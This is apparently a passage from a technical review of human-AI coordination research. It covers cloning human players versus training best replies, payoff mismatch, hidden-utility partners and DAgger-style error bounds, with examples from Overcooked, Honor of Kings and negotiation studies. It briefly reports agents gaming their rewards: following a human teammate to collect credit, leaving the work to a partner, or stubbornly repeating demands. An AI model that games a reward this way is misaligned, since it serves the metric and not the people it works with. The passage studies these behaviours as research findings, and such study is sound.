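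The agent's data were old, but fitting the same formula to new recordings would not have fixed the problem, because the formula was also too simple for the new payoff. It makes the logarithm of the odds a straight-line function of the player's own cluster size, so with everything else equal, the probability can only rise or only fall as the cluster grows. It cannot dip at six and recover at seven, whatever data the researchers use. Bhattacharya and colleagues acknowledged that an accurate account of human decisions might need nonlinear or discontinuous terms.

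People did not follow the threshold in their requests either. Takko and colleagues found that requests under the points payoff declined with cluster size much as they had in 2017, and only acceptances followed the points table. The old rule for requests therefore seems to hold fairly well under the new payoff, but the old rule for acceptances does not.

This fits poorly with the researchers' explanation that the agents made too many requests because of their old goal. If people's requests followed a similar pattern under both payoffs, a good copy of the 2017 requests should have suited the 2018 games too. The old goal would show more clearly in the agents' acceptances. In the example, the chance that an agent accepts drops from 0.58 at six to 0.40 at eight, in a range where people had become more willing to help. Such an agent would hold a team back by refusing useful swaps rather than by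 making too many requests.

### Working back from behaviour to a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning is the machine-learning counterpart of the economists' remedy. Researchers assume that the recorded people chose well, or at least better than chance, for some unknown reward. They describe the reward with a few adjustable weights and search for weights that would make the recorded actions good choices. If the payoff changes, they replace the part of the reward that changed, keep the rest, and compute the best behaviour for the new reward, which can include things that nobody did in the recordings.

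In an experiment with a published points table, the researchers already know the payoff and would have to infer whatever else people cared about, such as avoiding risk or being fair. An agent designer could then add these motives to the new payoff to predict how people will play under it. This works only if the motives stay the same when the payoff changes and the researchers have inferred the right ones.

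Finding the right rewards is hard because many rewards fit the same data, as in the maze with red doors. A reward of zero everywhere fits any data, since it makes every action equally good. A reward at the other extreme gives one point whenever a player does what the recorded people usually did. It explains their usual choices perfectly but is useless under a new payoff, because it only restates the old behaviour as a reward.

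Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) formalised this freedom in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*. In their two-player game, one player maximises the official reward and the other maximises a hidden reward. They prove that for any fixed rule of behaviour, some hidden reward makes the rule part of a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. A hidden reward that is always zero is enough to prove this. Hidden rewards can therefore represent every possible partner, but the same flexibility makes it hard to work out what a particular partner is after.

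The ambiguity also shows up in practice. Yu and colleagues drew hidden rewards at random and trained a player for each, but many of the 36 players turned out much alike, so the team kept 18 and discarded the rest as near-duplicates. Leaving the duplicates in made the final agent worse in two of the three kitchens where they tested this.

Mistakes are also hard to tell apart from preferences. The 2017 simulations suggested that people had made too little use of the information about their neighbours. But if we assume that people chose well for their reward, the same records imply that they did not care much about rescuing trapped players. A designer should build an agent that uses the information better if people were making a mistake, but such an agent will seem oddly keen to its partners if they did not care much about rescues.

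An analyst could not have told the two payoffs apart from the final positions in the Aalto games, because three complete clusters were the best ending under both. The analyst would have to look at the choices made during the games, mostly the acceptances.

### Partners who want something other than the score

Payoff mismatch also arises when the points table stays the same but the agent plays for the official score and its human partner wants something else.

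Yu and colleagues studied this case in Overcooked, the cooking game that Carroll and colleagues had used. To build agents for this game, researchers often use self-play to create a pool of varied partners, then train a final agent to play well with all of them. Every partner in the pool aims for the official score, so the final agent never practices with a partner who has other goals.

In a kitchen called Distant Tomato, a soup needs three onions or three tomatoes, the tomatoes are farther away, and a mixed soup earns nothing. Onion soup is the better strategy, and in one standard version of the two-stage method, every partner in the pool had learned to cook only that. If a person who likes tomatoes starts a tomato soup, the final agent may ruin it by adding an onion.

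The remedy, Hidden-Utility Self-Play, gives some of the training partners a reward of their own. The partner maximises

R_w(s, a₁, a₂) = w·φ(s, a₁, a₂),

where φ records game events, such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup, and the researchers draw the weights w at random. One partner may love tomatoes and another may dislike delivering. The final agent trains with 36 partners, half with hidden rewards and half that play for the official score. It still maximises the official score itself, but it learns to do so beside partners with various tastes. This sidesteps the ambiguity of reward inference, because the agent only has to cope with its partner's behaviour and need not find the one true reward behind it.

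The new agent's advantage was largest when its partner had a strong preference. With a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in the pot, it scored 278 in Distant Tomato, while three rival agents from the two-stage method scored between 16 and 23. When its partners were models fitted to human play, in three kitchens that had only onions, it did slightly better than the best rival in one kitchen and about as well in the other two.

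Yu and colleagues also recruited 60 volunteers in five groups, one for each kitchen. The volunteers first played freely and ranked the agents by how helpful they were, then tried to score as high as possible. Even then, some people in Distant Tomato favoured tomatoes. The new agent put a wrong ingredient into a pot containing tomatoes 0.21 times on average, against 0.37 to 0.41 for its rivals. It correctly added a tomato 1.41 times on average, which the rivals never did. With people who preferred onions it scored 340, within the rivals' range of 325 to 344, so its flexibility did not obviously lower its score.

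In a fifth kitchen, Many Orders, the new agent scored 383 with people, while the rivals scored 317 to 324. This result is weaker evidence that hidden tastes matter, because the agent did better largely by collecting soups from a middle pot that the others tended to ignore, and using all the pots is also good play under the official score. The agent could have learned to do this by practicing with more varied partners, whether or not the variety resembled human tastes.

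All these agents learned through self-play, so the study shows the harm in assuming that partners want the official score, but it doesn't directly measure how a fitted agent would perform. A fitted agent would have learned the recorded players' preferences along with their skills. That would help a partner who prefers tomatoes only if enough of the recorded players had preferred them too.

### Asking players what they want

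Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*, asked thirty experienced players of Honor of Kings, a battle-arena game between two teams of five, about their goals. Each player voted for up to five goals, choosing from a list of eight or adding their own. A high personal rating as the match's most valuable player got the most votes, ahead of winning. The other top goals were taking part in more of the action, having highlight moments and collecting resources.

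The researchers started from an existing agent trained only to win. In their simplest attempt to improve it, they added the players' goals to its reward. In simulation, the modified agent followed its partner throughout the game and won far less often. It had been earning reward for things its partner would have achieved alone, so it had learned to be nearby when they happened.

Their own method pays the agent only for the difference it makes. They first let the original agent play beside a human proxy and estimate V₀(s), the total reward for the human's goals that the proxy can expect from situation s. The gain from an action a is then

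Δ(s, a) = E[Gᴴ | s, a] − V₀(s),

where Gᴴ is the total reward for the human's goals when the new agent is the partner. Training encourages actions with a positive gain and keeps the original reward for winning alongside.

In the tests with people, one person and four agents played against a fixed team. Half of the 30 players ranked in the top 1% and half in the top 30%. Each played 20 matches without knowing which kind of agent their teammates were.

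| | Top 1%, original agent | Top 1%, new agent | Top 30%, original agent | Top 30%, new agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches won | 52% | 46.7% | 34% | 30% |
| Most-valuable-player score | 8.86 | 10.28 | 7.44 | 9.1 |
| Highlight moments | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Participation rate | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Resources | 5.3 | 6.28 | 4.98 | 5.8 |

Players did better on all four personal goals with the new agent and gave it higher ratings, even though they won less often. If each person divided the 20 matches equally between the two agents, each percentage is based on 150 matches, and chance could easily produce drops of 4 or 5 points. But the win rate also fell slightly in the simulations, where each agent played 10,000 games, so the small drop is probably real.

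Whether the new agent is a better teammate depends on the payoff. Its teams win slightly fewer matches, but it does clearly better on the goals that players listed. An experimenter who scores only wins would record a decline, although the players experienced an improvement.

People show a preference for being useful even in a much simpler task. In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025) analysed 287 people who each caught moving targets with an agent. Targets had different point values and disappeared once either player caught them. The stated aim was to maximise the team score, but everyone received 5 dollars regardless of score.

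The five agents followed hand-written rules. One, called Ignorant, planned its own best route and ignored the person's. Another, called Omit, left alone any target the person was about to catch. The other three were variants of Omit. One also paused between targets, one kept to the other half of the screen, and one went for the least valuable targets. Each participant tried two agents and chose between them, once with at most five targets on the screen and once with at most fifteen.

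Ignorant scored more points than any other agent, but people chose it in only 20% of its pairings when targets were scarce and 23% when they were plentiful. People scored least when teamed with it. They chose Omit in 65% and 62% of its pairings. Ignorant's teams had the highest total when there were few targets, closely followed by Omit's, and Omit's teams did about as well or slightly better when there were many. Considerate behaviour therefore lowered the team's score little or not at all.

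The gap between the person's score and the agent's score predicted these choices, but neither score alone predicted them well. People preferred agents whose score was close to their own, and they minded falling behind the agent more than getting ahead of it. When targets were scarce, people avoided agents that took targets the person was already chasing.

People could dislike an agent that yielded to them too often. They preferred the agent that took the least valuable targets in 67% of its pairings when targets were scarce, but in only 44% when targets were plentiful. With fifteen targets on the screen, a sensible player ignores the low-value ones, so an agent that collects them wastes its time.

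These choices show what people want in a partner more than what they were trying to achieve during the game, because participants chose after the round and the choice did not affect their pay. The finding still matters for anyone who infers a reward from all-human data. If people in the data sometimes left a valuable target for a teammate out of courtesy, an analyst who considered only the points would count that as a mistake.

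### A modelled partner with an unchanged goal

An agent modelled on people can be a good partner when the goal stays the same. *Human social motor solutions for human-machine interaction in dynamical task contexts* (Nalepka, Lamb et al., 2019) tested one in a shepherding game, where two players steer markers that repel a small herd of virtual sheep to drive the herd into a circle and keep it there. Pairs with one person and one agent did as well as pairs of people. According to a later review, *Human-inspired strategies for controlling swarm systems* (Nalepka, Patil et al., 2025), novices with the agent also performed about as well as novices with a human expert, and 63% of the agent's partners thought it was a person.

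The agent reproduces two strategies that earlier pairs had discovered. In the simpler one, each player chases the sheep on their own side that has strayed farthest. Pairs who relied on it often failed when the herd was hard to control. The most successful pairs switched to the second strategy once they had gathered the herd, sweeping back and forth around it like a moving fence.

The model has a rule for picking a sheep and equations for moving towards it. The basic equation for the agent's distance r from the centre of the circle is

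r̈ + b·ṙ + ε·(r − (r_T + r_min)) = 0,

where r_T is the chosen sheep's distance from the centre, and b and ε set the damping and stiffness of the movement. Like a damped spring, the equation pulls the agent to a point just outside the sheep, so that the sheep flees inwards. A similar equation controls the agent's angle. When the chosen sheep is close enough to the centre, a damping term in that second equation turns negative and the agent starts to sweep.

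This success does not count against payoff mismatch as an explanation for failures elsewhere, because the task had the same goal throughout. The pairs whose behaviour inspired the model had to gather the herd and keep it in the circle, and so did the people who later played with the agent. The result does show that an agent modelled on people is not necessarily a poor partner for them.

Unlike the cloned Aalto rule, the model also has a separate goal that a designer can change. The researchers had the agent measure every distance from the centre of the circle, so a designer can send the herd somewhere else by moving that centre and keeping the rest of the model.

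The model faced a harder test when pairs walked around a space of about 6 by 3.5 metres in virtual reality instead of moving their hands over a table. The best pairs stopped sweeping and circled the herd in one direction. An agent that copied the tabletop movements would presumably have kept sweeping. The researchers removed the terms that produce sweeping from the model and adjusted the stiffness and damping to suit each setting. In simulation, the quick tabletop agents then moved back and forth and the slower virtual-reality agents circled, though nobody had programmed either pattern. The goal and the simple rule for choosing a sheep carried over to the new setting, but the visible strategy changed, as one would expect from Lucas's distinction.

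Nalepka and colleagues' review also reports that people worked well with the agent in versions of the game where players had to transport objects between locations. That goal differs from containment, so these versions are the closest the shepherding work comes to a change of payoff. The result would be evidence that a fitted rule can survive such a change only if the agent kept its old target and settings. If the researchers replaced them, they supplied the new goal themselves.

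## Copying a teammate and replying to one

Unlike the shepherding agent, whose designers could change its explicit target, a cloned agent has only a rule for what people tend to do next. That rule can make it a poor partner even if the team's payoff is exactly the same as in the recorded sessions. Because the goal has not changed in that case, the problem is criterion mismatch alone.

A variant of the furniture example shows how far prediction and score can pull apart. Two cooks each choose the left or the right pot without seeing the other's choice. The team scores 10 if they choose different pots and 0 if they choose the same one. In the recordings, people chose left 70% of the time, independently of each other. If an agent goes left with probability q and its partner plays as the recorded people did, the expected score is

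J = 10 × [0.7 × (1 − q) + 0.3 × q] = 7 − 4q.

| Agent | Chance of predicting a recorded choice | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Always left | 70% | 3 |
| Exact copy, left 70% of the time | 58% | 4.2 |
| Always right | 30% | 7 |

In this game, agents that predict people more accurately score lower with them. To make a clone's behaviour steadier, a designer may have it always take its most probable action. That turns the exact copy into the agent that always goes left, and the score drops from 4.2 to 3.

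The copy does worse even if people adapt to their partner. Someone who notices that the agent always goes right can go left every time, and the team then scores 10. With the copy, the team can't score more than 7, whatever the person does.

The shortfall of a cloned agent π against the best reply π* has two parts:

J(π*, h) − J(π, h) = [J(π*, h) − J(h, h)] + [J(h, h) − J(π, h)].

The left-hand bracket is the headroom, the amount by which the best reply beats a human partner. The right-hand bracket is the copying error, the amount by which the clone falls short of the person it replaced. In the pot game, the headroom is 2.8 and the copying error is zero. More recordings can reduce the copying error but not the headroom. A clone may do badly because of copying error alone, so its poor performance is weak evidence against copying as an aim unless another agent does better than a human partner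 would.

### When a copy is good enough

A best reply can't score higher than a copy if the recorded players were at a Nash equilibrium, because each was already playing the best reply to the others. For example, if one cook always takes the left pot and the other always takes the right, a copy of either cook scores 10 with the other. The people who chose left 70% of the time were not at an equilibrium, since each of them would have gained by going right more often.

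The equilibrium also has to be a good one. If both cooks choose at random with equal odds, neither can raise the team's average score alone, so a copy is as good as any other partner. But that average is 5, half of what the team could score.

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, assume that an agent's future partners already play some equilibrium. Cars trained by self-play, for example, may learn to avoid each other perfectly but all drive on the wrong side of the road for the country they will enter. A few recorded actions are not enough to clone how people drive, but they may be enough to show which side people use.

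Ideally, a designer would list every equilibrium and choose the one that makes the recorded actions most probable. That is impractical in a complex game, so Lerer and Peysakhovich combine self-play with cloning. In their method, observationally augmented self-play, each agent i learns to maximise

Jᵢ(π) + λ Σ log πᵢ(a|s),

where Jᵢ is its expected reward, the sum runs over the recorded pairs of situation and action, and λ sets the weight of the recordings.

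The first test was a traffic game in which ten simulated drivers, each with a limited view, cross a grid to reach their goals. Separate runs of self-play settled on different sides of the road, and drivers from different runs did badly together. With a few observations of each driver, agents trained on the combined objective learned which side to use and earned nearly as much reward as drivers that had trained together, while agents trained by cloning alone did not. In a second game, a version of the stag hunt in which players must take a risk to achieve a joint goal, the method could learn conventions that self-play alone almost never reaches.

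The partners in these tests were trained agents, which makes the premise easier to satisfy than with people. The pot game shows what can happen when the premise fails. The equilibrium that best fits the 70% recordings is to choose at random with equal odds, because either fixed division of the pots gives zero probability to choices that people made. An agent that plays this way scores 5 with the recorded people, which is more than a copy scores but 2 points less than the best reply.

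A clone can do badly even when every recorded pair used a good convention, if the pairs used different ones. Suppose that in half the recorded pairs the first cook always took the left pot and the second took the right, while the other half did the reverse. Every pair scored 10. A clone that cannot tell which kind of partner it has will choose at random and average 5 with every partner. There is no headroom, so all 5 lost points are copying error, even though the clone has the lowest training loss possible given what it observes. Letting the clone remember its partner's last choice would be enough to fix the problem.

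### Practising with a copy in five kitchens

Carroll and colleagues dropped the assumption that people play an equilibrium. They used recordings only to build models of people, then trained an agent purely for reward with one of these models as its partner. Their comparison of this agent with a clone and with self-play agents is the founding experiment on the question.

In their version of Overcooked, two players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it for 20 points. The researchers collected games played by pairs of people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, and dropped those that were too short or scored about as badly as one person working alone.

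| Kitchen | What the players must coordinate | Games kept |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Moving in a small space without colliding | 16 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Dividing the work so that each does what their side of the kitchen favours | 17 |
| Coordination Ring | Getting around a loop without blocking each other | 16 |
| Forced Coordination | Passing items across, since neither player can serve a soup alone | 12 |
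| Counter Circuit | Handing onions over a counter instead of carrying them around it | 15 |

For each kitchen, the researchers split the games at random into two halves and fitted a separate clone to each half. One clone was available for building agents. The other served as the human proxy, and most agents were paired with it only in the test. Each clone was a small neural network that received 64 hand-designed features, such as the distance to the nearest onion or to a pot that was ready. The researchers added a rule that made a stuck clone act at random. In the first three kitchens, most of the clones did about as well as an average person when paired with themselves. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, they did much worse.

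Four kinds of agent then played with the proxy. The first was the clone itself. The second was self-play agents, some trained in the usual way and others in a group of three, a variant called population-based training. The third, the reply agent, had learned by reinforcement learning to score well with the clone as its partner. The fourth, a "gold standard" agent, had trained with the proxy itself, so its score estimates that of the best reply.

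If the reply agent practised with a competent clone from the start, it often learned to let the clone do all the work. In every kitchen except Forced Coordination, the researchers therefore started it in self-play and gradually switched its partner to the clone.

The self-play agents, which were trained without human data, did extremely well when paired with themselves but far worse with the proxy. The clone tended to score higher than they did with the proxy. The reply agent, which had trained with the clone as its partner, tended to score higher still but remained below the gold standard.

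The gap between the clone and the gold standard was large. Most of it was probably room to improve by replying to a teammate instead of copying one, because the clone and the proxy came from the same method and the same pool of players and so should resemble each other closely. But in the last two kitchens the proxy was a weak player, and an agent can gain a lot there by making up for faults that real people don't have.

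Comparing the clone with the reply agent also tests more than the training criterion. The clone learned from about eight games per kitchen. The reply agent trained with a partner built from the same recordings, but it also had the payoff, a full picture of the kitchen and millions of time steps of practice. Its advantage includes ordinary skill at the game as well as better coordination.

A best reply is also only as good as its model of the partner. In two kitchens, the researchers replaced reinforcement learning with a planner that used predictions of its partner's actions to search for near-optimal actions of its own. The planner did well with the proxy as its partner when it also used the proxy as its model. When it used the clone as its model, it and the proxy often got stuck in a loop and earned little or nothing, partly because all the agents in this test chose their actions deterministically,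 so nothing broke the cycle.

### Sixty people in the same kitchens

Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 Mechanical Turk users to test the agents with people. Each user played all five kitchens with one type of agent: self-play, population-based or reply. The reply agent scored significantly higher overall than the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population-based agent (p < 0.01).

The reply agent's lead depended on the kitchen. It beat both rivals and scored more than pairs of people had in Cramped Room, in Coordination Ring and from one of the two starting positions in Asymmetric Advantages. From the other starting position, training had gone badly and the agent left most of the hard work to its partner. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, where the clone was a poor model of people, the reply agent scored only about as well as the better of its rivals.

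The overall lead also depended on which games the researchers counted. They removed 41 games in which people mostly watched the agent or got in its way, apparently to see how it would react. With those games restored, the lead over self-play narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). The main effect of agent type also weakened, to F(2, 250) = 4.10, which corresponds to p ≈ 0.018, although the paper reports p < 0.01.

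The pattern may be weaker partly because people learn, while the proxy does not. In Cramped Room, the self-play agents kept to one route for delivering soup even when someone was in the way. The proxy never learned to move, but people could work out the habit and step aside. The reply agent needed this help less, so it gained less from it.

The researchers did not pair the clone with real people, but the human pairs allow an indirect comparison, because an exact copy of a person should score about what a person scores. Where the reply agent beat human pairs, it presumably would have beaten a perfect clone too. This is the study's best evidence of room for improvement with real partners, and it comes from the kitchens where the clone was good enough to practise with. The baseline is slightly rough, though, because the human pairs played games of about 1,200 time steps and the researchers took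 their scores after 400, when the players had no reason to hurry for a deadline.

### Negotiators that settled too easily

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) found a related problem in negotiation. They recorded 5,808 typed conversations in which two people divided books, hats and balls. The items were worth 10 points in total to each person, but neither knew how the other valued each item, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. The researchers trained a model to imitate these conversations and found it "overly willing to compromise".

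The clone was given the value of each item to it, so the problem was not missing payoff information. Part of the problem was that, as Lewis and colleagues point out, a model that imitates people often gives accepting an offer a higher likelihood than any particular counter-offer, because there are fewer ways to say yes. Suppose people accept 40% of the time, always in the same words, and otherwise make one of ten equally common counter-offers. Accepting is then the most probable single reply, even though people usually refuse.

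The researchers also made the model favour likely words more strongly by doubling the scores it assigned to possible next words, which is the same as squaring the probabilities and rescaling them. Doing this to whole replies in this example would raise the chance of accepting from 40% to about 82%. The real model chose word by word, so the effect may have been weaker, but it may still have made the clone agree more often.

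Lewis and colleagues tried to make the clone bargain better in two ways. They trained it further by reinforcement learning, with a fixed copy of the clone as its opponent. They also had it plan ahead by simulating how the conversation might end after each of ten possible replies. Then all the versions negotiated with people, who believed they were talking to other people.

| Agent | Agent's score | Person's score | Sum | Talks that ended in a deal |
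|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 4.7 | 5.8 | 10.5 | 76.5% |
| Clone with reward training | 4.3 | 5.0 | 9.3 | 67.3% |
| Clone with planning | 5.2 | 5.4 | 10.6 | 72.1% |
| Clone with both | 4.6 | 4.2 | 8.8 | 57.2% |

When the clone reached a deal, it averaged 6.2 points and its partner 7.6, which fits the complaint that it gave in too easily. But its partners hardly benefited. People in the original recordings averaged 6.0 points and agreed 80.1% of the time. If that average counts failed talks as zero, as the later tests did, they earned about 7.5 per deal, almost the same as the clone's partners. Much of what the clone gave up seems to have benefited neither side. In 66.2% of its deals, neither side could have gained without a loss to the other, compared with 76.9% of deals between people.

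The more aggressive agents did not clearly solve the problem. The version with both improvements averaged 8.0 points per deal with people, but so many people walked away that its average over all talks was no better than the clone's. Against the clone, it had scored 8.3 and reached a deal in 94.4% of talks. It had learned to negotiate well with an opponent that gives in, but people sometimes chose to get nothing rather than give in to an agent that kept repeating the same demand.

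These agents aimed for their own score rather than the joint score, so the experiment is only a partial parallel to teamwork. The version with both improvements had the worst joint score of the four (the sum in the table). Training for a reward helps a team only if the reward is the team's and the practice partner reacts roughly as people do.

### Clones beside real partners in 2025 and 2026

More recent experiments have paired cloned agents with people, which Carroll and colleagues had not done. In *Moving Out*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) built a computer game in which two players carry objects of different shapes and weights through narrow passages to a goal area. They collected over 1,000 recordings from 36 students and fitted several clones. The strongest was a diffusion policy, which generates an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point and can represent several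 ways of acting in the same situation.

Their own agent, BASS, draws four candidate actions from the same kind of model and predicts what the partner might do. A second model then predicts where the objects would end up, and the agent picks the candidate that would bring them closest to the goal. A plain clone lacks this step of choosing among human-like actions by their effect on the task.

With 32 new human partners, the task completion rate was 0.39 for the clone and 0.65 for BASS. When agents trained on one group of students played with agents trained on another, the rates were 0.26 and 0.30, so simulated partners greatly understated the difference. People complained that the clone held on to objects it should have passed and went for small items while they slowly dragged a heavy one alone. The decision to come and help takes up only a moment of a recording, so it counts for little in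 the cloning loss, but the team may not finish without it.

BASS also trained on a wider set of examples, which Kang and colleagues created by altering the partner's movements in the recordings. We therefore can't attribute the whole gain to its better choice of actions. Copying error probably also caused much of the clone's shortfall. The recorded pairs took about 30 seconds on average to deliver everything, so an exact copy of one of those players should have been a capable partner.

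*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) shows most clearly the difference between imitating a teammate poorly and training for the wrong objective. In the study, an assistant helps a person build a house in Minecraft without seeing the plan. One assistant started as a model of people building houses and was then fine-tuned to imitate an experienced player who had helped others build. Another learned the best reply to a model of a human builder, much as the reply agent had in Overcooked.

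People rated the imitating assistant 1.7 out of 5 for helpfulness, the reply-trained assistant 3.1 and an expert human assistant 4.0. In simulation, the imitating assistant placed about 3% of the house and saved its partner almost no work, while the reply-trained one placed 26%. A perfect copy of the expert would have scored 4.0, more than either assistant, so the imitating assistant failed mainly because it copied inaccurately.

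The copy was poor because it had too little data to learn from. Laidlaw and colleagues had recorded five people in 18 building sessions, and only half of those included a helper. Trying 540 combinations of training settings did not make up for the missing data. When an assistant learned by practice, the simulated builder mattered more than the recorded helper. The clone that predicted people most accurately built too slowly, finishing 71% of a house in 20 minutes when people finished 95%. The researchers instead used a model that predicted people slightly less well but built at a human pace, because it generally produced better assistants.

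An agent trained with the cloning loss can also learn to reply if it copies someone who replies well. In the pot game, a clone of a player who always goes right would score 7. Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026) do this on a larger scale in *CooT*. They used the method of Yu and colleagues to create 36 partners with hidden preferences, and trained a best reply to each. Their agent, CooT, then learned to predict what the best reply to a partner would do, given records of up to five earlier games with that partner.

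An ordinary clone learned from the same kind of best-reply examples but saw no earlier games. It resembles the cook who has learned two conventions and can't tell which applies. Thirty-six people each played eight rounds of Coordination Ring with each of four agents.

| Agent | Average score | Collaboration rating | People who chose it as the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone of best replies | 51.0 | 2.0 | 5 |
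| Maximum Entropy Population | 53.0 | 3.4 | 8 |
| Hidden-Utility Self-Play | 40.5 | 2.7 | 5 |
| CooT | 63.5 | 4.0 | 18 |

Maximum Entropy Population, like Hidden-Utility Self-Play, trains one agent with a varied group of simulated partners. With human partners, the clone scored about as well as Maximum Entropy Population but received the lowest rating for collaboration, so people may dislike a cloned partner for reasons the score doesn't measure. Wang and colleagues also tested the agents with simulated partners in the same kitchen, where the clone scored 26 and Hidden-Utility Self-Play scored 41. When people played, the clone scored higher than Hidden-Utility Self-Play. This clone imitated trained agents, so its result is weak evidence of how a clone of human players would do in the same test.

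The 2019 finding that a clone beats self-play is less secure now that self-play has improved. Carroll and colleagues trained separate agents for each kitchen. They thought it unlikely that the reply agent did better merely because practice with a clone had shown it more varied situations. But they allowed that training on a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost performance, and they wanted to test this with a single agent for arbitrary kitchens. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that later work found self-play across many kitchens can, without any recordings of human play, produce agents that cooperate well with people.

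Zhang and colleagues also show how the role of clones has changed. They still use clones of human players as test partners in the five original kitchens, but they included no clones among the six kinds of agent that 73 people played with in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit.

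## Situations that all-human recordings do not contain

A clone learns only from situations that the recorded people reached. It can predict people well in all those situations and still fail in a team, because its own mistakes lead to situations that are not in the recordings.

Suppose a clone is trained on recordings of pairs of people carrying a table through a doorway, and then carries the table with a human partner. It turns slightly late, and the table tilts. The partner steps back to level the table. In the recordings, people stepped back only when they were about to put the table down, so the clone lowers its end. The partner bends to catch the table, and the team is now in a position that no recorded pair reached. The clone has to guess its next move, and the partner's response may take them even further from the data.

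Clones can also get lost in this way without a partner. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trained a clone to play Super Mario Bros. by imitating a planning program. The planner always jumped well before an obstacle. The clone sometimes ended up right against one and often stayed there, and more recordings did not help because the planner never got into that position. In a racing game, a clone of a human driver kept falling off the track however many laps the researchers added. Most of the laps were very similar and showed little about how to recover from a mistake.

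### How small errors add up

Let C(π) be the expected total cost of following the rule π for T steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1. Let e be the expert, meaning the person or program that the clone imitates, and let ε be the clone's average error rate in situations that the expert reaches. Ross and Bagnell had already proved that

C(π) ≤ C(e) + εT².

If an agent errs in one step out of a hundred (ε = 0.01) and the game lasts 50 steps (T = 50), the extra cost can be as high as 0.01 × 50² = 25, half of the highest possible cost.

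This can happen if all the errors fall in the first step. A clone that errs half the time in the first step and never afterwards has an average error rate of 0.5/50 = 0.01. If a wrong first step ruins the whole game, the expected extra cost is 0.5 × 50 = 25. If errors are equally likely at every step, and the first one ruins the rest of the game, the expected extra cost is about 11. The formula gives an upper bound, and many clones will do better.

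Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). Researchers fit a clone and let it play, then ask the expert what to do in each situation the clone reached. They add the answers to the data and fit the clone again. After several rounds, the data include the clone's typical mistakes and how the expert would recover from them.

Suppose the final rule has an error rate of ε in the situations that it reaches itself, and that a single mistake costs at most u if the expert takes over afterwards. Then

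C(π) ≤ C(e) + uεT.

With u = 1, the extra cost in the example is at most 0.5 instead of 25. But if nobody can repair a mistake, u can be as large as T, and the upper bound returns to 25. The two error rates are also measured in different situations, so a clone that errs 1% of the time in the situations the expert reaches may err far more often in those it reaches itself.

In the racing game, the DAgger agent stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds. In Super Mario Bros., the best version covered about 3,000 units of distance per stage, out of a possible 4,200 to 4,300. The gain was much smaller when Ross and colleagues applied the method to reading handwritten words letter by letter, where DAgger got 85.5% of the letters right and ordinary training got 83.6%. The program's guess about one letter was only a small part of its input for the next, so after a mistake its input still resembled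 the training data. A teammate's actions usually have larger effects, because another person reacts to them.

Using DAgger for a hybrid team would also take a lot of people's time. Each round would need new sessions with human partners and someone to judge what a person would have done in the agent's place.

### When longer games do less damage

The square in the first formula comes from multiplying two factors of T. With an error rate of ε per step, the chance of at least one error in the game may be as high as εT, and a single error may spoil all T steps. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) avoids the first factor by showing that fitting with the logarithmic loss, the usual loss for behavioural cloning, directly limits the chance that the clone and the expert differ anywhere in a game.

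That chance is the same whether the expert plays while the clone names the choices it would make, or the other way round, because the two games are identical until the expert's and clone's choices first differ. The researchers can therefore use the expert's games to estimate how likely the clone is to go wrong in its own. One error may still lose the whole game, but they now multiply by the number of steps once instead of twice.

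For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, the result is

loss ≤ 8R · log(2M/δ)/n,

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here n is the number of recorded games, M is the number of candidate rules and R is the highest possible total reward. With 1,000 recorded games, 1,000 candidate rules and δ = 0.05, the loss is at most about 4.2 points in a 50-step game worth up to one point per step. In a 100-step game it is at most about 8.5, so doubling the length doubles the ceiling instead of quadrupling it.

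The result requires that one of the candidate rules is exactly the expert's and that the number of candidates does not grow with the length of the game. The second condition is usually met if the same rule applies at every step. Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, using trained agents as experts. The share of the reward that the clone lost did not increase with the length of the task.

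Recordings of people fit these conditions less well. People often act differently in the same situation, and Foster and colleagues proved that for such experts, the number of recorded games needed to keep the loss below a fixed level can still grow with the square of the game's length. The candidate rules also may not include the true one. In the Aalto game, for example, people could remember earlier rounds, but no version of the fitted formula took those rounds into account. Cloning can work better in long tasks than the classical bound suggests, but this is less certain for clones of people.

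### The partner is part of the environment

For an agent in a team, what happens next depends on its own action a and its partner's action b. Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026), in *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*, write the probability of the next situation s′ as an average over partners and their choices:

p(s′|s, a) = E[ P(s′|s, a, b) ].

If new partners respond as the recorded ones did, p stays the same and the theory for single agents still applies. If they respond differently, the agent's environment has changed, even though the room, objects and rules are the same.

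Unlike an obstacle in Super Mario Bros., a new partner can behave differently from the recorded ones, so even a perfect copy of a person can reach unfamiliar situations. Suppose that recorded partners gave way at a doorway in 99 out of 100 meetings, so the people in the recordings learned to walk straight ahead. A new partner gives way only half the time. The copy still walks straight ahead and collides in half the meetings, but only 1 in 100 recorded meetings shows what to do after a collision.

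*Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) examines what learning from recordings can guarantee when players depart from expected behaviour. In its setting, a mediator recommends an action to every player, as a navigation app recommends routes to drivers. The mediator learns from recordings of an expert mediator whose advice everyone followed.

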